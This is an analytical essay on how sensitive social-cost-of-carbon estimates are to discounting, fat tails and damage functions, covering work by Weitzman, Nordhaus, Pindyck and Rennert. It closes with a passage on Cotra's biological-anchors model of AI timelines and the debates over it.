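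Weitzman traced fat tails to a lack of evidence. If growth follows a normal distribution and economists know its mean and spread, their forecast has a thin tail. If they have to estimate both from a limited number of observations, the forecast follows a Student t distribution, which has a fat tail. The expected value of an extra guaranteed unit of future consumption is then infinite. Discounting can't change this, because any fraction of an infinite amount is still infinite.

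His main example was climate sensitivity. Doubling CO2 would cause about 1.2°C of warming by itself, but feedbacks amplify it:

S = 1.2 / (1 − F)

where F is the combined strength of the feedbacks. An F of 0.6 gives 3°C and an F of 0.83 gives 7°C. If warming soils and wetlands also release greenhouse gases, adding 0.067 to F, the 7°C becomes 11.5°C. After averaging 22 studies and allowing for such releases, Weitzman assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

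Evidence about moderate warming does little to determine the tail. In 2010 Weitzman compared three distributions for climate sensitivity, all with a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C:

| Chance that climate sensitivity is at least | 6°C | 10°C | 15°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tail (Pareto) | 6.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Intermediate tail (lognormal) | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| Thin tail (normal) | 1.9% | 0.00007% | practically zero |

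### Conditions for an infinite loss

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used a simpler version of the theorem to show how much it requires. Near zero consumption, he let the probability density be proportional to c^k, where a lower k means a fatter tail. Utility there is proportional to −c^(1−η). Expected utility is finite only if

k + 2 − η > 0

The condition holds when k is 1.5 and η is 2.5, but fails when k is 1 and η is 3.5. A fat tail therefore produces an infinite loss only if people are also sufficiently risk-averse.

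The theorem also requires utility to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought this unrealistic. A society with this utility function would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could wipe out consumption, even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20. He added that the theorem does not compare policies. Even with an infinite expected loss, the tail may be irrelevant to a decision if no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes.

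Nordhaus also examined historical collapses in consumption and found that their tail was not fat enough to satisfy the theorem. This is fairly weak evidence about warming, since no economy in those records experienced 6°C of warming. In the published article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011), he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and he found no universal rule for deciding when economists should use cost-benefit analysis. In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its particulars.

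Pindyck rejected unlimited marginal utility in his contribution to the symposium, *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). Once a modeller sets a limit, the expected value is finite even with a fat tail, but it depends heavily on the limit chosen. In the invented example above, limiting the loss from every disaster beyond the second row to 99 makes the fat-tailed total 0.73. Raising the limit to 999 makes it 4.3.

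Pindyck also showed that with such a limit, a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. One reason is that a fat-tailed distribution can have more probability at the extreme but less in the moderately bad range. If greenhouse gases settle at 1,000 parts per million, Weitzman's thin-tailed distribution gives a 43% chance of at least 6°C of warming, and his fat-tailed one gives 39%. Someone who considered everything beyond 6°C equally disastrous would therefore have slightly more reason to act under the thin tail.

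Newbold and Daigneault (2008), in *Climate Response Uncertainty and the Expected Benefits of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions*, tested how far into the tail a modeller must go before the theorem affects the result. They calculated how much consumption people would give up today for one extra unit in a hundred years. Without uncertainty, the answer was 0.0196 units. With two fat-tailed distributions that ran up to 10,000°C, the answers were 8 × 10^40 and 5 × 10^64 units. When they cut both distributions off at 50°C, both answers fell to about 0.0197.

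The damage function in that test was very mild, since 50°C of warming would have reduced consumption by only about a third. In a second model, Newbold and Daigneault assumed that 10°C of warming would cost half of GDP. Allowing for uncertainty then multiplied people's willingness to pay to avoid climate change by about 15 to 20. But they got this large effect by averaging the distributions from 21 studies of climate sensitivity, which treats the studies as competing readings of the same data. When they treated each study as independent evidence, the combined distribution was much narrower and the effect almost disappeared.

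### Fat tails in PAGE

In *High impact, low probability*, Dietz (2009) put fat tails into PAGE. The Stern Review had capped climate sensitivity at 4.5°C and the damage exponent at 3. Dietz removed both caps, which gave a 1% chance of a sensitivity above 8.2°C and a 1% chance of an exponent above 3.8. Without climate policy, the world then lost all of its consumption before 2200 in 5% of his 1,000 draws, compared with none under the Review's inputs. Policies aimed at stabilizing greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million lowered the share to 0.5%.

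Dietz had to cap the loss to get a finite result. With Stern's ρ and η, climate change cost 11.8% of consumption when he capped losses at 75%, 15.3% at 99%, and 18.6% when the cap was just below 100%. With the cap at 99%, raising ρ from 0.1% to 3% lowered the cost from 15.3% to 2.8%. Time preference still mattered because the catastrophes were unlikely and mostly more than a century away.

Dietz argued that the cost approaches a ceiling as the cap approaches 100%. The ceiling depends on counting a draw in which everything is lost as a 100% loss, which limits how much 5% of draws can add to the average. In Weitzman's theorem, the loss of utility in such a draw has no limit. Dietz's result is therefore good evidence about what happens with a cap, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

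The tails still had a large effect when Dietz discounted heavily. With ρ at 3% and η at 3, which implies a discount rate of around 7%, the average social cost of carbon was $106 per ton of CO2, compared with $431 under Stern's ρ and η. The $106 figure is roughly ten times the price in Nordhaus's standard DICE run, even though that run used a lower discount rate.

### Pindyck's case against the models

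Pindyck extended his criticism to the models as a whole in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). He answered the title's question with "very little" and called the models "close to useless" for analysing policy.

Pindyck started with the inputs that modellers have to choose without decisive evidence. Economists can defend values of ρ and η that change the social cost of carbon severalfold, so a modeller can obtain almost any figure. Nordhaus's own runs support the premise that the figure is this sensitive to ρ and η. However, calling ρ arbitrary blurs the difference between an ethical judgement, which people can give reasons for, and a guess about an unknown fact. Any method of comparing present costs with future damage also needs a discount rate.

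Climate sensitivity is a question of fact, but Pindyck argued that scientists cannot measure the feedbacks well enough to narrow the range of estimates. In the formula above, a small error in F produces a large error in estimated warming when F is close to 1.

Pindyck's criticism of the damage function is harder to answer. Economic theory gives no reason for damage to rise with the square of temperature, and the modellers themselves had admitted having little evidence about severe warming. Weitzman had described the usual way of subtracting damage from output as a historical accident that survived because the formula was simple and easy to adjust.

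Pindyck also argued that the possibility of catastrophe matters most for the social cost of carbon, and that the models provide no information about it. He concluded that the models create an illusion of knowledge. A carbon price calculated to the nearest dollar looks like a scientific estimate, even though it depends on an equation somebody chose for convenience.

Modellers often respond to such doubts by drawing the uncertain inputs at random, as PAGE does. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017), Pindyck replied that this gains nothing when nobody knows which probability distributions to use. Some of Weitzman's 2010 results illustrate the problem. He assumed that greenhouse gases settle at 750 parts per million and that all the damage arrives suddenly in 150 years, with half of consumption lost at 6°C of warming and 99% at 12°C. He used a discount rate of 6%, so a low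 rate does not explain the results.

| Assumption | Share of consumption people would give up to avoid the damage |
|---|---|
| Standard case: lognormal tail, warming capped at 18°C | 42% |
| Thin tail | 19% |
| Fat tail | 73% |
| Warming capped at 12°C | 9% |
| Warming capped at 24°C | 62% |
| DICE's damage function | about 0% |

Weitzman drew a milder conclusion than Pindyck. He thought this sensitivity should make economists especially cautious about advice based on the models, but he did not think it made the models worthless.

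### Expert surveys and the defence of models

Pindyck proposed asking experts directly about catastrophic outcomes. In a survey published in 2019 as *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, he asked how likely climate change was to reduce GDP by various amounts, including 20% or more, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent an extreme loss. He did not ask what would cause the loss. He then calculated

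average social cost of carbon = present value of the GDP loss avoided / total tons of emissions avoided

The experts' answers implied $200 or more per ton of CO2, with large differences between experts. Removing outliers and keeping only the experts who were confident in their answers lowered the estimate to $80 to $100.

Pindyck's survey method is simple, and its results are plainly opinions. But he still needed a discount rate to calculate the present value, and the experts had no more observations of extreme warming than the modellers did. The survey replaces a doubtful damage equation with judgements whose reasoning is hidden.

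John Weyant, and separately Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, defended the models in the same 2017 journal issue as Pindyck's second article. They accepted that the models had serious weaknesses, but argued that critics can examine explicit assumptions and researchers can improve them. Weitzman had made a similar point against the Stern Review ten years earlier. He complained that the Review used the PAGE model without committing to it, and asked how its advice could be judged except through "some overall model where assumptions and specifications are spelled out clearly".

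Researchers could later find and replace DICE's faulty climate equations because Nordhaus had published them, which supports this defence. The errors also show the defence's limits, since publishing an assumption does not ensure that anyone corrects it quickly, and better climate equations do not supply the missing evidence about damage at 5°C.

In *The Social Cost of Carbon, Risk, Distribution, Market Failures* (2021), Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz criticized standard models for what they leave out as well as for their inputs. The omissions include extreme risks, effects on inequality, and market failures such as firms' weak incentives to develop clean technology. Stern and Stiglitz argued that these omissions systematically make climate action look too expensive and its benefits too small. They preferred to set a limit on warming based on the risks of exceeding it, then work out which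 carbon price and other policies would meet it. This reduces the role of the damage function, but people who disagree about damage or the interests of future generations may disagree about the limit instead.

### Using a doubtful model to explain a disagreement

Pindyck's doubts about the inputs are mainly a reason to distrust the carbon price a model produces. They matter less for a substitution run, because two economists can discover that they disagree about the damage exponent even if neither knows its true value. His survey would be less useful for finding such disagreements, because two experts could give the same probability of a 20% loss for different reasons.

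The dismal theorem creates a bigger problem, because if the expected loss is infinite under both sides' values, substituting one side's values for the other's gives no difference to explain. Capping the loss solves this, but people can also disagree about the cap, so the analyst should vary it along with ρ and η.

Leaving out a relevant risk can make the explanation wrong. The PAGE runs had already given different results for two pairs of ρ and η that give nearly the same price in DICE, and Weitzman found a larger gap in his own model. With greenhouse gases at 750 parts per million, people in his model would give up 1% of their consumption to avoid the damage with Nordhaus's ρ and η, and 42% with Weitzman's ρ = 0 and η = 3. He reported that DICE gives practically the same results for both pairs, because the standard version omits the risk that makes the choice between them matter.

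## What moved later estimates of the social cost of carbon

Estimates of the social cost of carbon rose steeply after the Stern–Nordhaus dispute. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. For a ton of CO2 emitted around 2020, the average estimate was $25 in studies published before 2008, $124 in those from 2008 to 2015, and $168 in later ones.

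Discounting could explain most of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus in 2007, but it may not explain the later rise in estimates, because researchers also revised their climate equations, damage functions and growth forecasts over the same years. The spread among today's estimates could have a different cause from the rise. If every modeller adopted the same lower discount rate, the average estimate would rise, but discounting would explain none of the remaining spread.

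### The US government's 2010 method

US agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and before 2010 they used different values for a ton of CO2. An interagency working group therefore calculated a common value. It ran DICE, PAGE and FUND with the same five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, and drew climate sensitivity from the same probability distribution. It ran each model at constant discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5% instead of choosing ρ and η. It kept each model's damage function and gave the three models equal weight.

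For a ton of CO2 emitted in 2010, the averages across the three models were $35 at 2.5%, $21 at 3% and $5 at 5%, in 2007 dollars. Halving the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% therefore raised the value sevenfold. The models also differed at the same discount rate. At 3%, the average was about $30 in PAGE, $28 in DICE and only $6 in FUND. The group had given all three the same discount rate, growth forecasts and climate sensitivity, so the difference must come from the damage functions or the remaining equations. Because the official values averaged the three models, they showed the effect of the discount rate but not the disagreement about damage.

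In 2013 the group reran newer versions of the three models at the same discount rates. At 3%, the estimate for a ton emitted in 2015 rose from $24 to $38, and none of that increase came from discounting. The uncertainty was large even at that one rate. The 95th percentile was $109, although climate sensitivity was the only uncertain input that the group had harmonized across the models, as Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues point out in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*.

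### From $44 to $185

In 2017 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported that these models had fallen behind the research. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) responded with a new model, GIVE, in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*. GIVE makes 10,000 random draws of its uncertain inputs and adds up four kinds of damage: deaths from changing temperatures, agricultural losses, energy costs and sea-level rise. With a discount rate that starts at 2%, the mean estimate is $185 per ton of CO2, and 90% of the draws fall between $44 and $413.

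Rennert and colleagues changed the 2016 version of DICE in steps to show where the increase came from. Prices are in 2020 dollars.

| Step | Mean, per ton of CO2 | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | $44 | |
| GIVE at 3%, with DICE's damage function | $59 | 11% |
| GIVE at 3%, with its own damage functions | $80 | 15% |
| GIVE at 2%, with its own damage functions | $185 | 74% |

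"Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2" concluded that the lower discount rate was the largest single cause of the increase. Its table supports this, but the discount rate's share depends on the order of the changes. The rate was cut last, and that step accounted for 74% of the total increase. If the same cut had come first and had the same proportional effect, it would have raised the estimate from $44 to about $102, which is 41% of the total increase. The three steps multiplied the estimate by 1.34, 1.36 and 2.31, so on a logarithmic scale the last one accounts for 58% of the rise.

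The first step, from DICE-2016 to GIVE at 3%, also lowered the discount rate, because DICE-2016 discounts at more than 4% a year on average this century. The same step introduced new emissions scenarios, in which median CO2 emissions fall to roughly 40% of today's level by 2100. Lower emissions normally reduce the damage from an extra ton, so the $15 increase may be the net result of larger changes in opposite directions.

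Rennert and colleagues obtained their 2% rate from ρ = 0.2% and η = 1.24, which by the Ramsey rule implies growth of 1.45% a year. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce the calculation in a different model. Because the discount rate also depends on growth, the same ρ and η gave a rate above 2% in that model, whose economy grows faster in the near term.

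### Nordhaus's last revision of DICE

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, almost doubled the damage coefficient in DICE and replaced its carbon cycle. If governments continue their current policies, the new version gives a social cost of carbon of $66 per ton of CO2 in 2020. Barrage and Nordhaus also ran it at a series of constant discount rates, and the results are close to those of GIVE:

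| Discount rate | DICE-2023 (2019 dollars) | GIVE (2020 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $32 | |
| 4% | $49 | |
| 3% | $87 | $80 |
| 2.5% | | $118 |
| 2% | $176 | $185 |
| 1.5% | | $308 |
| 1% | $485 | |

The two models have different damage functions and growth forecasts, yet they give nearly the same estimate at the same discount rate. Barrage and Nordhaus called this surprising and took it as evidence of how much the rate matters. The agreement is weaker evidence that either estimate is correct, because both could be too low for the same reason. For instance, neither model allows warming to slow productivity growth.

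The remaining disagreement about discounting is also different from the one in 2007. Both teams start from a risk-free rate of 2%. Barrage and Nordhaus then add a reward for bearing risk. They assume that ordinary investments earn 5 percentage points more than safe ones, and that the returns from cutting emissions are half as closely tied to the economy as those of ordinary investments. The near-term rate is therefore

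2% + 0.5 × 5% = 4.5%

and it declines over time. (Weitzman had used the same one half as an illustration in 2007.) GIVE adds no market risk premium of this kind. It discounts each of its 10,000 paths at a rate that depends on economic growth along that path.

At a constant 2%, DICE-2023 gives $176, so the extra return for risk accounts for most of the difference between its $66 and GIVE's $185. Stern and Nordhaus had argued over how much weight future people deserve, but by 2024 the two leading American estimates differed mainly in whether they treated cutting emissions as a risky investment or a kind of insurance. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that the evidence for their figure of one half is thin.

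DICE's estimate of the social cost of carbon is also sensitive to the assumed damage from warming. Another literature review supports a damage coefficient three times as high, which implies a loss of about 9% of output at 3°C of warming instead of 3.1%. That coefficient nearly doubles the estimate, from $66 to $124, about the same effect as lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2%.

### What separates published estimates

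Rennert and colleagues traced the changes from one model to another, whereas Moore and colleagues studied the whole literature. Moore's team recorded 31 features of each estimate, such as its discount rate and whether the model included tipping points, and used a regression to relate these features to the logarithm of the estimate. The regression compared estimates within the same paper so that general differences between research teams would not distort the results.

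| Source of the differences | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 25% |
| Choice of model, and doubt about which model is right | 24% |
| Lasting damage to the economy or its growth | 13% |
| Climate and carbon-cycle equations | 7% |
| Damage-function parameters | 6% |
| Limited substitution between nature and other goods | 5% |
| Learning about the climate over time | 5% |
| Uncertain economic growth and population | 5% |
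| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 4% |
| Other features | 5% |

Discounting is the largest single factor, but even with η included it accounts for less than a third of the explained variance. Most of the rest comes from structural assumptions. Moore and colleagues also compared the highest tenth of the estimates with the others. The odds of including lasting damage were 8.2 times as high in the top tenth, while the odds of including uncertainty about ρ were only 1.4 times as high.

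These shares reflect what researchers chose to vary, which may not be what matters most in the world. Climate tipping points account for 0% of the explained variance, but only about 2% of published estimates include them, so they could not explain much of the variation however large their effect.

Moore and colleagues therefore also surveyed people who had published such estimates. They contacted 176 and received 48 complete answers. On average, respondents put the literature's estimate at $60 per ton of CO2 and the true figure at $142. They attributed $13 of the $82 difference to discounting (ρ and η together), $16 to the damage function, and most of the rest to missing structural features. The largest of these features, also at $13, was limited substitution between nature and other goods, which Sterner and Persson had added to DICE in 2008.

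Moore and colleagues then reweighted the published estimates to match the discount rates and model features that experts prefer. The mean rose to $283, with a 90% range of $32 to $874. To break down the difference from DICE, they averaged over 30 random orders of the changes. In a separate test, adding all nine structural features they studied to a model like DICE, with everything else unchanged, raised the mean from $186 to $367.

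The $283 figure depends on how the reweighting handles combinations of features that few modellers have tried. Moore and colleagues used a machine-learning method that averages over the closest existing estimates and cannot predict how features would interact in untested combinations. When they summarized the same literature with the regression, in which the effects of the features multiply, the mean more than doubled to $633.

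Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, reviewed the literature independently and gave more weight to discounting. He found that ρ and η are key assumptions and that the total damage at 2.5°C of warming matters less. He attributed the upward trend to changing ethical views. His central estimate is $200 to $250 per ton of CO2, or $700 to $900 per ton of carbon (his abstract swaps the two units). Like Moore and colleagues, he found much higher values when warming affects growth. But he suspected that journals' preference for striking results had pushed estimates up, whereas most of the surveyed experts thought published estimates were too low.

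### Uncertainty within models and between them

An earlier comparison, by Gillingham and colleagues (including Nordhaus) in 2018, seems to contradict the finding that structure matters so much. They varied population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity in each of six well-known models. Some of the models were too slow to run thousands of times, so the researchers ran each one on a small grid of input values, fitted a simple equation that reproduced its results, and used the equation for their random draws.

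They found that uncertainty about the three inputs mattered more than the differences between the models. Productivity growth usually had by far the largest effect, because faster growth produces both more emissions and a larger economy for climate change to damage.

The two findings are compatible because the researchers meant different things by "structure". Gillingham and colleagues compared existing models, whose designers had made many of the same choices, while Moore and colleagues measured the effect of adding features that those models usually lack. The outcomes also differed. Gillingham and colleagues looked at emissions, temperature and output as well as the social cost of carbon, and only up to 2100. They did not vary the discount rate, so they could not compare its effect with that of growth.

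*Economic consequences of the spatial and temporal variability of climate change* (2023) allows a rough comparison between the effects of the growth scenario and the discount rate. At a discount rate of 3%, the social cost of carbon is $95 in a scenario of fast growth powered by fossil fuels, about 2.7 times the $35 in a scenario of slow growth that also has high emissions. In a middle scenario, lowering the discount rate from 4% to 1.5% raises the value by about the same factor, from $30 to $82. Accounting for how warming varies by place and year adds only about 26%, whatever the scenario or discount rate.

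### Damage estimates since 2020

The damage function remains one of the least settled parts of the calculation. In DICE-2023, warming of 3°C reduces output by 3.1%. Of that, 1.6 points come from a survey of existing studies, 1 point is for tipping points, and 0.5 points are what Barrage and Nordhaus added on their own judgement for effects the studies omit. They consider the function unsuitable for warming above 4°C.

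Some of the omitted effects may be large. *The mortality cost of carbon* adds deaths caused by changing temperatures to DICE-2016 and leaves everything else, including the discount rate, unchanged. This raises the 2020 social cost of carbon from $37 to $258 per ton of CO2. Deaths are also the largest item in GIVE, but they contribute only $90, even though GIVE discounts the future less. One likely reason is that DICE-2016's baseline has much higher emissions and therefore much more warming. Agriculture contributes $84 in GIVE, with a 90% range from a benefit of $23 to a cost of $263. Sea-level rise contributes $2.

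Other economists estimate damage directly from records of past temperature and output. Most compare each region's output in its own hot and cool years, which misses anything that affects all regions at once. In a 2024 working paper, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig instead used changes in average global temperature, arguing that these are more closely linked to storms, heavy rain and extreme heat than local temperatures are. They estimated that 1°C of warming lowers world GDP by 12%, and put the social cost of carbon above $1,000 per ton of CO2, more than five times GIVE's value. For comparison, lowering the discount rate in DICE-2023 from 2% to 1% raises its estimate less than threefold.

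The main weakness of this approach is that global average temperature provides only one observation a year, or about sixty since 1960. A few warm years that happened to precede recessions with other causes, such as the 1970s oil shocks, could therefore strongly influence the estimate. Bilal and Känzig tested for several such causes and still found a large effect. It is also uncertain whether brief temperature swings have the same effects as lasting warming, which gives people time to adapt but may also cause cumulative damage.

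Critics found flaws in a second high estimate. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz reported in *Nature* that past emissions had already committed the world to a 19% loss of income by about 2050, compared with a world without further climate change. A network of central banks built the results into its climate scenarios. Other researchers then found that removing one country, Uzbekistan, whose data were faulty, cut the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. Another critic showed that the analysis understated its uncertainty because it treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they are.

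*Nature* retracted the article in December 2025. Kotz and his co-authors corrected their analysis and put the loss by mid-century at 17%, with a wider uncertainty range. The corrected estimate is still far above DICE's, and the retraction is not evidence that damage is small. But the error shows that such projections can be fragile when analysts extend a statistical relationship many decades beyond the data.

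### Official values as a policy lever

The social cost of carbon depends heavily on a few assumptions, so a government can change its official value substantially without disputing any climate science. In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group that had produced the US values. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept the group's models but counted only damage inside the United States, and used discount rates of 3% and 7%.

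The US Government Accountability Office later compared the old and new values for a ton of CO2 emitted in 2020. The old method gave about $50 at a 3% discount rate. Counting only domestic damage reduced this to about $7, and raising the discount rate to 7% reduced it to about $1. Each change divided the value by roughly seven, so the choice of whose damage to count mattered as much as the discount rate, though it had played little part in the Stern–Nordhaus dispute.

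Both changes had some basis in federal guidance from 2003, which told agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7% and to focus on effects within the United States. The higher rate approximates the return on private capital, so the argument for it resembles Nordhaus's. But Nordhaus never used a rate that high in the DICE runs described above, and the guidance allowed lower rates for effects that span generations. If every country ignored foreign damage, each would leave out most of the harm its emissions cause, and all would cut emissions too little.

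The Biden administration restored the global value in 2021. Its figure of $51 at a 3% discount rate was essentially the earlier estimate, updated for a later emission year and newer dollars. In December 2023 the EPA replaced it with estimates based on newer climate and damage research. The central value was $190 at a near-term discount rate of 2%, with alternatives of $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. Unlike the 2017 change, the 2023 update revised nearly every part of the calculation. Rennert's decomposition suggests that the lower discount rate still accounted for much of the increase.

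According to Moore and colleagues, Germany's environment agency estimates the social cost of carbon using a version of FUND that gives extra weight to losses in poor countries. The estimate is $223 per ton of CO2 with ρ at 1% and $777 with ρ at zero. The agency uses the lower figure as its main benchmark and the higher one for sensitivity tests.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump disbanded the US working group again and withdrew its estimates. In the same order, he criticized the measure's scientific basis and told the EPA to consider dropping it from federal decisions. In May the White House budget office instructed agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. When an agency leaves climate damage out of a cost-benefit comparison, it in effect values a ton of CO2 at zero, which is below the low end of the 90% ranges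 from both Rennert and colleagues ($44) and Moore and colleagues ($32).

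## Cotra's 2020 model of when training transformative AI becomes affordable

Nordhaus's critics could test his advice because he had published DICE. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave AI forecasters a model they could test in the same way. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when somebody could first afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI. She defined transformative AI in a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that would make economic growth ten times faster. She released the report as a draft with a public spreadsheet, and wrote in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that she had concentrated on the structure of the framework and that the numbers were "very much in flux".

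### From four inputs to a date

The model measures computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Its first input is the FLOP that training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew this number, so Cotra based six estimates of it on biology and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | computation a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
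| Short horizon | a roughly brain-sized neural network, trained on tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | the same, with tasks lasting hours to days | 30% |
| Long horizon | the same, with tasks lasting weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | a network whose size matches the information in the human genome | 10% |
| Evolution | computation performed by all nervous systems over evolution | 10% |

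The other 10%, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

For the three horizon anchors, the requirement is the computation the network uses per second, multiplied by the length of a training task and the number of tasks. Cotra's central guess was that the network would use about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times as much as the brain. If each task lasts 50,000 seconds (14 hours) and training takes 2 × 10^13 tasks, the requirement is 10^34 FLOP.

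The other three inputs determine when anyone can afford that much. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every 2 to 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Training becomes affordable in the first year when

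spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ requirement with 2020 algorithms

Suppose spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which five years of better algorithms make equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP at 2020 standards. The requirement of 10^34 FLOP is about six million times larger, or 22.6 doublings. Together the three trends give 1.2 doublings a year, so the gap closes in about 19 years, in 2044. A requirement ten times higher would delay that date by less than three years.

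Cotra repeated this calculation for the whole range of requirements to get a probability for each year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her own median was 2050.

### Other people's inputs

Cotra also tried more aggressive and more conservative settings. One summary of Cotra's model gives a range of 2036 to 2100 around the median of 2052. Readers could enter their own values in the spreadsheet.

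Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) changes several of Cotra's inputs and gets a median of 2036. It shortens the time algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for training to 1.3 to 1.6 years, assumes a network about a thirtieth the size of Cotra's, and lowers the combined weight of the evolution and genome anchors from 20% to 4%. It doesn't report the effect of each change separately, but the example above allows a rough estimate for the first two. There, the faster algorithmic progress alone moves the date from 2044 to 2039. The smaller network alone moves it to about 2036, because in Cotra's model a smaller network also needs less training data.

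The most systematic attempt to run Cotra's model with other people's inputs used forecasts from a 2022 tournament. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar entered into the model the median answers of 31 or 32 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
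| FLOP per dollar, 2024–25 | 3.8 × 10^18 (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10^17 |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Most expensive training run, 2024–25 | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090. Most of the difference came from the inputs for spending growth and, to a lesser extent, falling prices. The questions did not match Cotra's inputs exactly. For instance, the superforecasters forecast retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

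Much of the disagreement remained after these substitutions. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, the superforecasters gave a median answer of 3.75%. They may have thought training would require much more computation than the model assumed, which the substitutions could not test because the tournament had not asked about it. They may also have rejected the model's premise that enough computation leads to transformative AI. The direct question also used a somewhat different definition of transformative AI, world output growing by more than 15% in a year.

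### Cotra's 2022 revision

Two years after the report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35% (*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*).

The most important change, in her view, was that she required less of a transformative AI. She had assumed that it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. She therefore lowered her estimates of the network size and the length of training task needed. She also stopped assuming that the first such system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so she gave more weight to short training tasks, and she added an anchor for a language model scaled up to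 about the size of a brain.

The equations also changed. The 2020 model extrapolated spending and technical progress as fixed trends, but Cotra now thought that profitable AI would attract more investment, which would speed up research, and that AI might do some of the research itself.

Cotra made one large numerical correction. Because of better chips, bulk discounts and more efficient use of the hardware, a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. In the example above, this correction makes training affordable less than three years earlier.

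Cotra revised her 2020 forecast in 2022 mainly because she had changed her mind about what an AI must be able to do to count as transformative. Someone comparing only the inputs of the two forecasts could therefore miss the main reason for the revision.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach. He began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that biology provides very little information about how much computation an AI will need, since that depends on how people eventually build it. He noted that Cotra's proposal required about ten trillion times the single-brain figure that earlier forecasters had used. Pindyck had similarly complained that climate modellers chose their inputs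 arbitrarily.

Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were too late. He argued that if 2020 training methods stayed unaffordable until the 2050s, researchers would probably invent cheaper methods first.

A reader who shares his doubt about the anchors can enter a lower compute requirement, or spread the probability over a wider range, without changing how the model works. His argument about new methods concerns the equations, which treat algorithmic progress as a steady percentage improvement. The model allows for breakthroughs only by lowering, over time, the probability that every anchor is too low. A user could represent a method that needs less compute by lowering the requirement, but would have to decide for themselves when it would be invented.

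Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the model. It estimates when even an expensive method would become affordable, which puts a rough upper limit on the date. Karnofsky denied that it assumes transformative AI will come from the methods of 2020. He added that the report gave people who expected AI sooner for other reasons no argument for changing their minds. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful.

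This answers the argument about cheaper methods well, because they can only bring the date forward. It is less convincing about the anchors, because an upper limit is useful only if the true requirement is unlikely to be far above them, and Yudkowsky denied that biology could show this. The limit also depends on how fast spending grows and prices fall. Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets* quotes Karnofsky's claim that the different ways of running the analysis "all point to transformative AI this century". But with the superforecasters' most conservative inputs, Hadshar found only a 31% chance of it by 2100.

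### How the inputs compare with what happened

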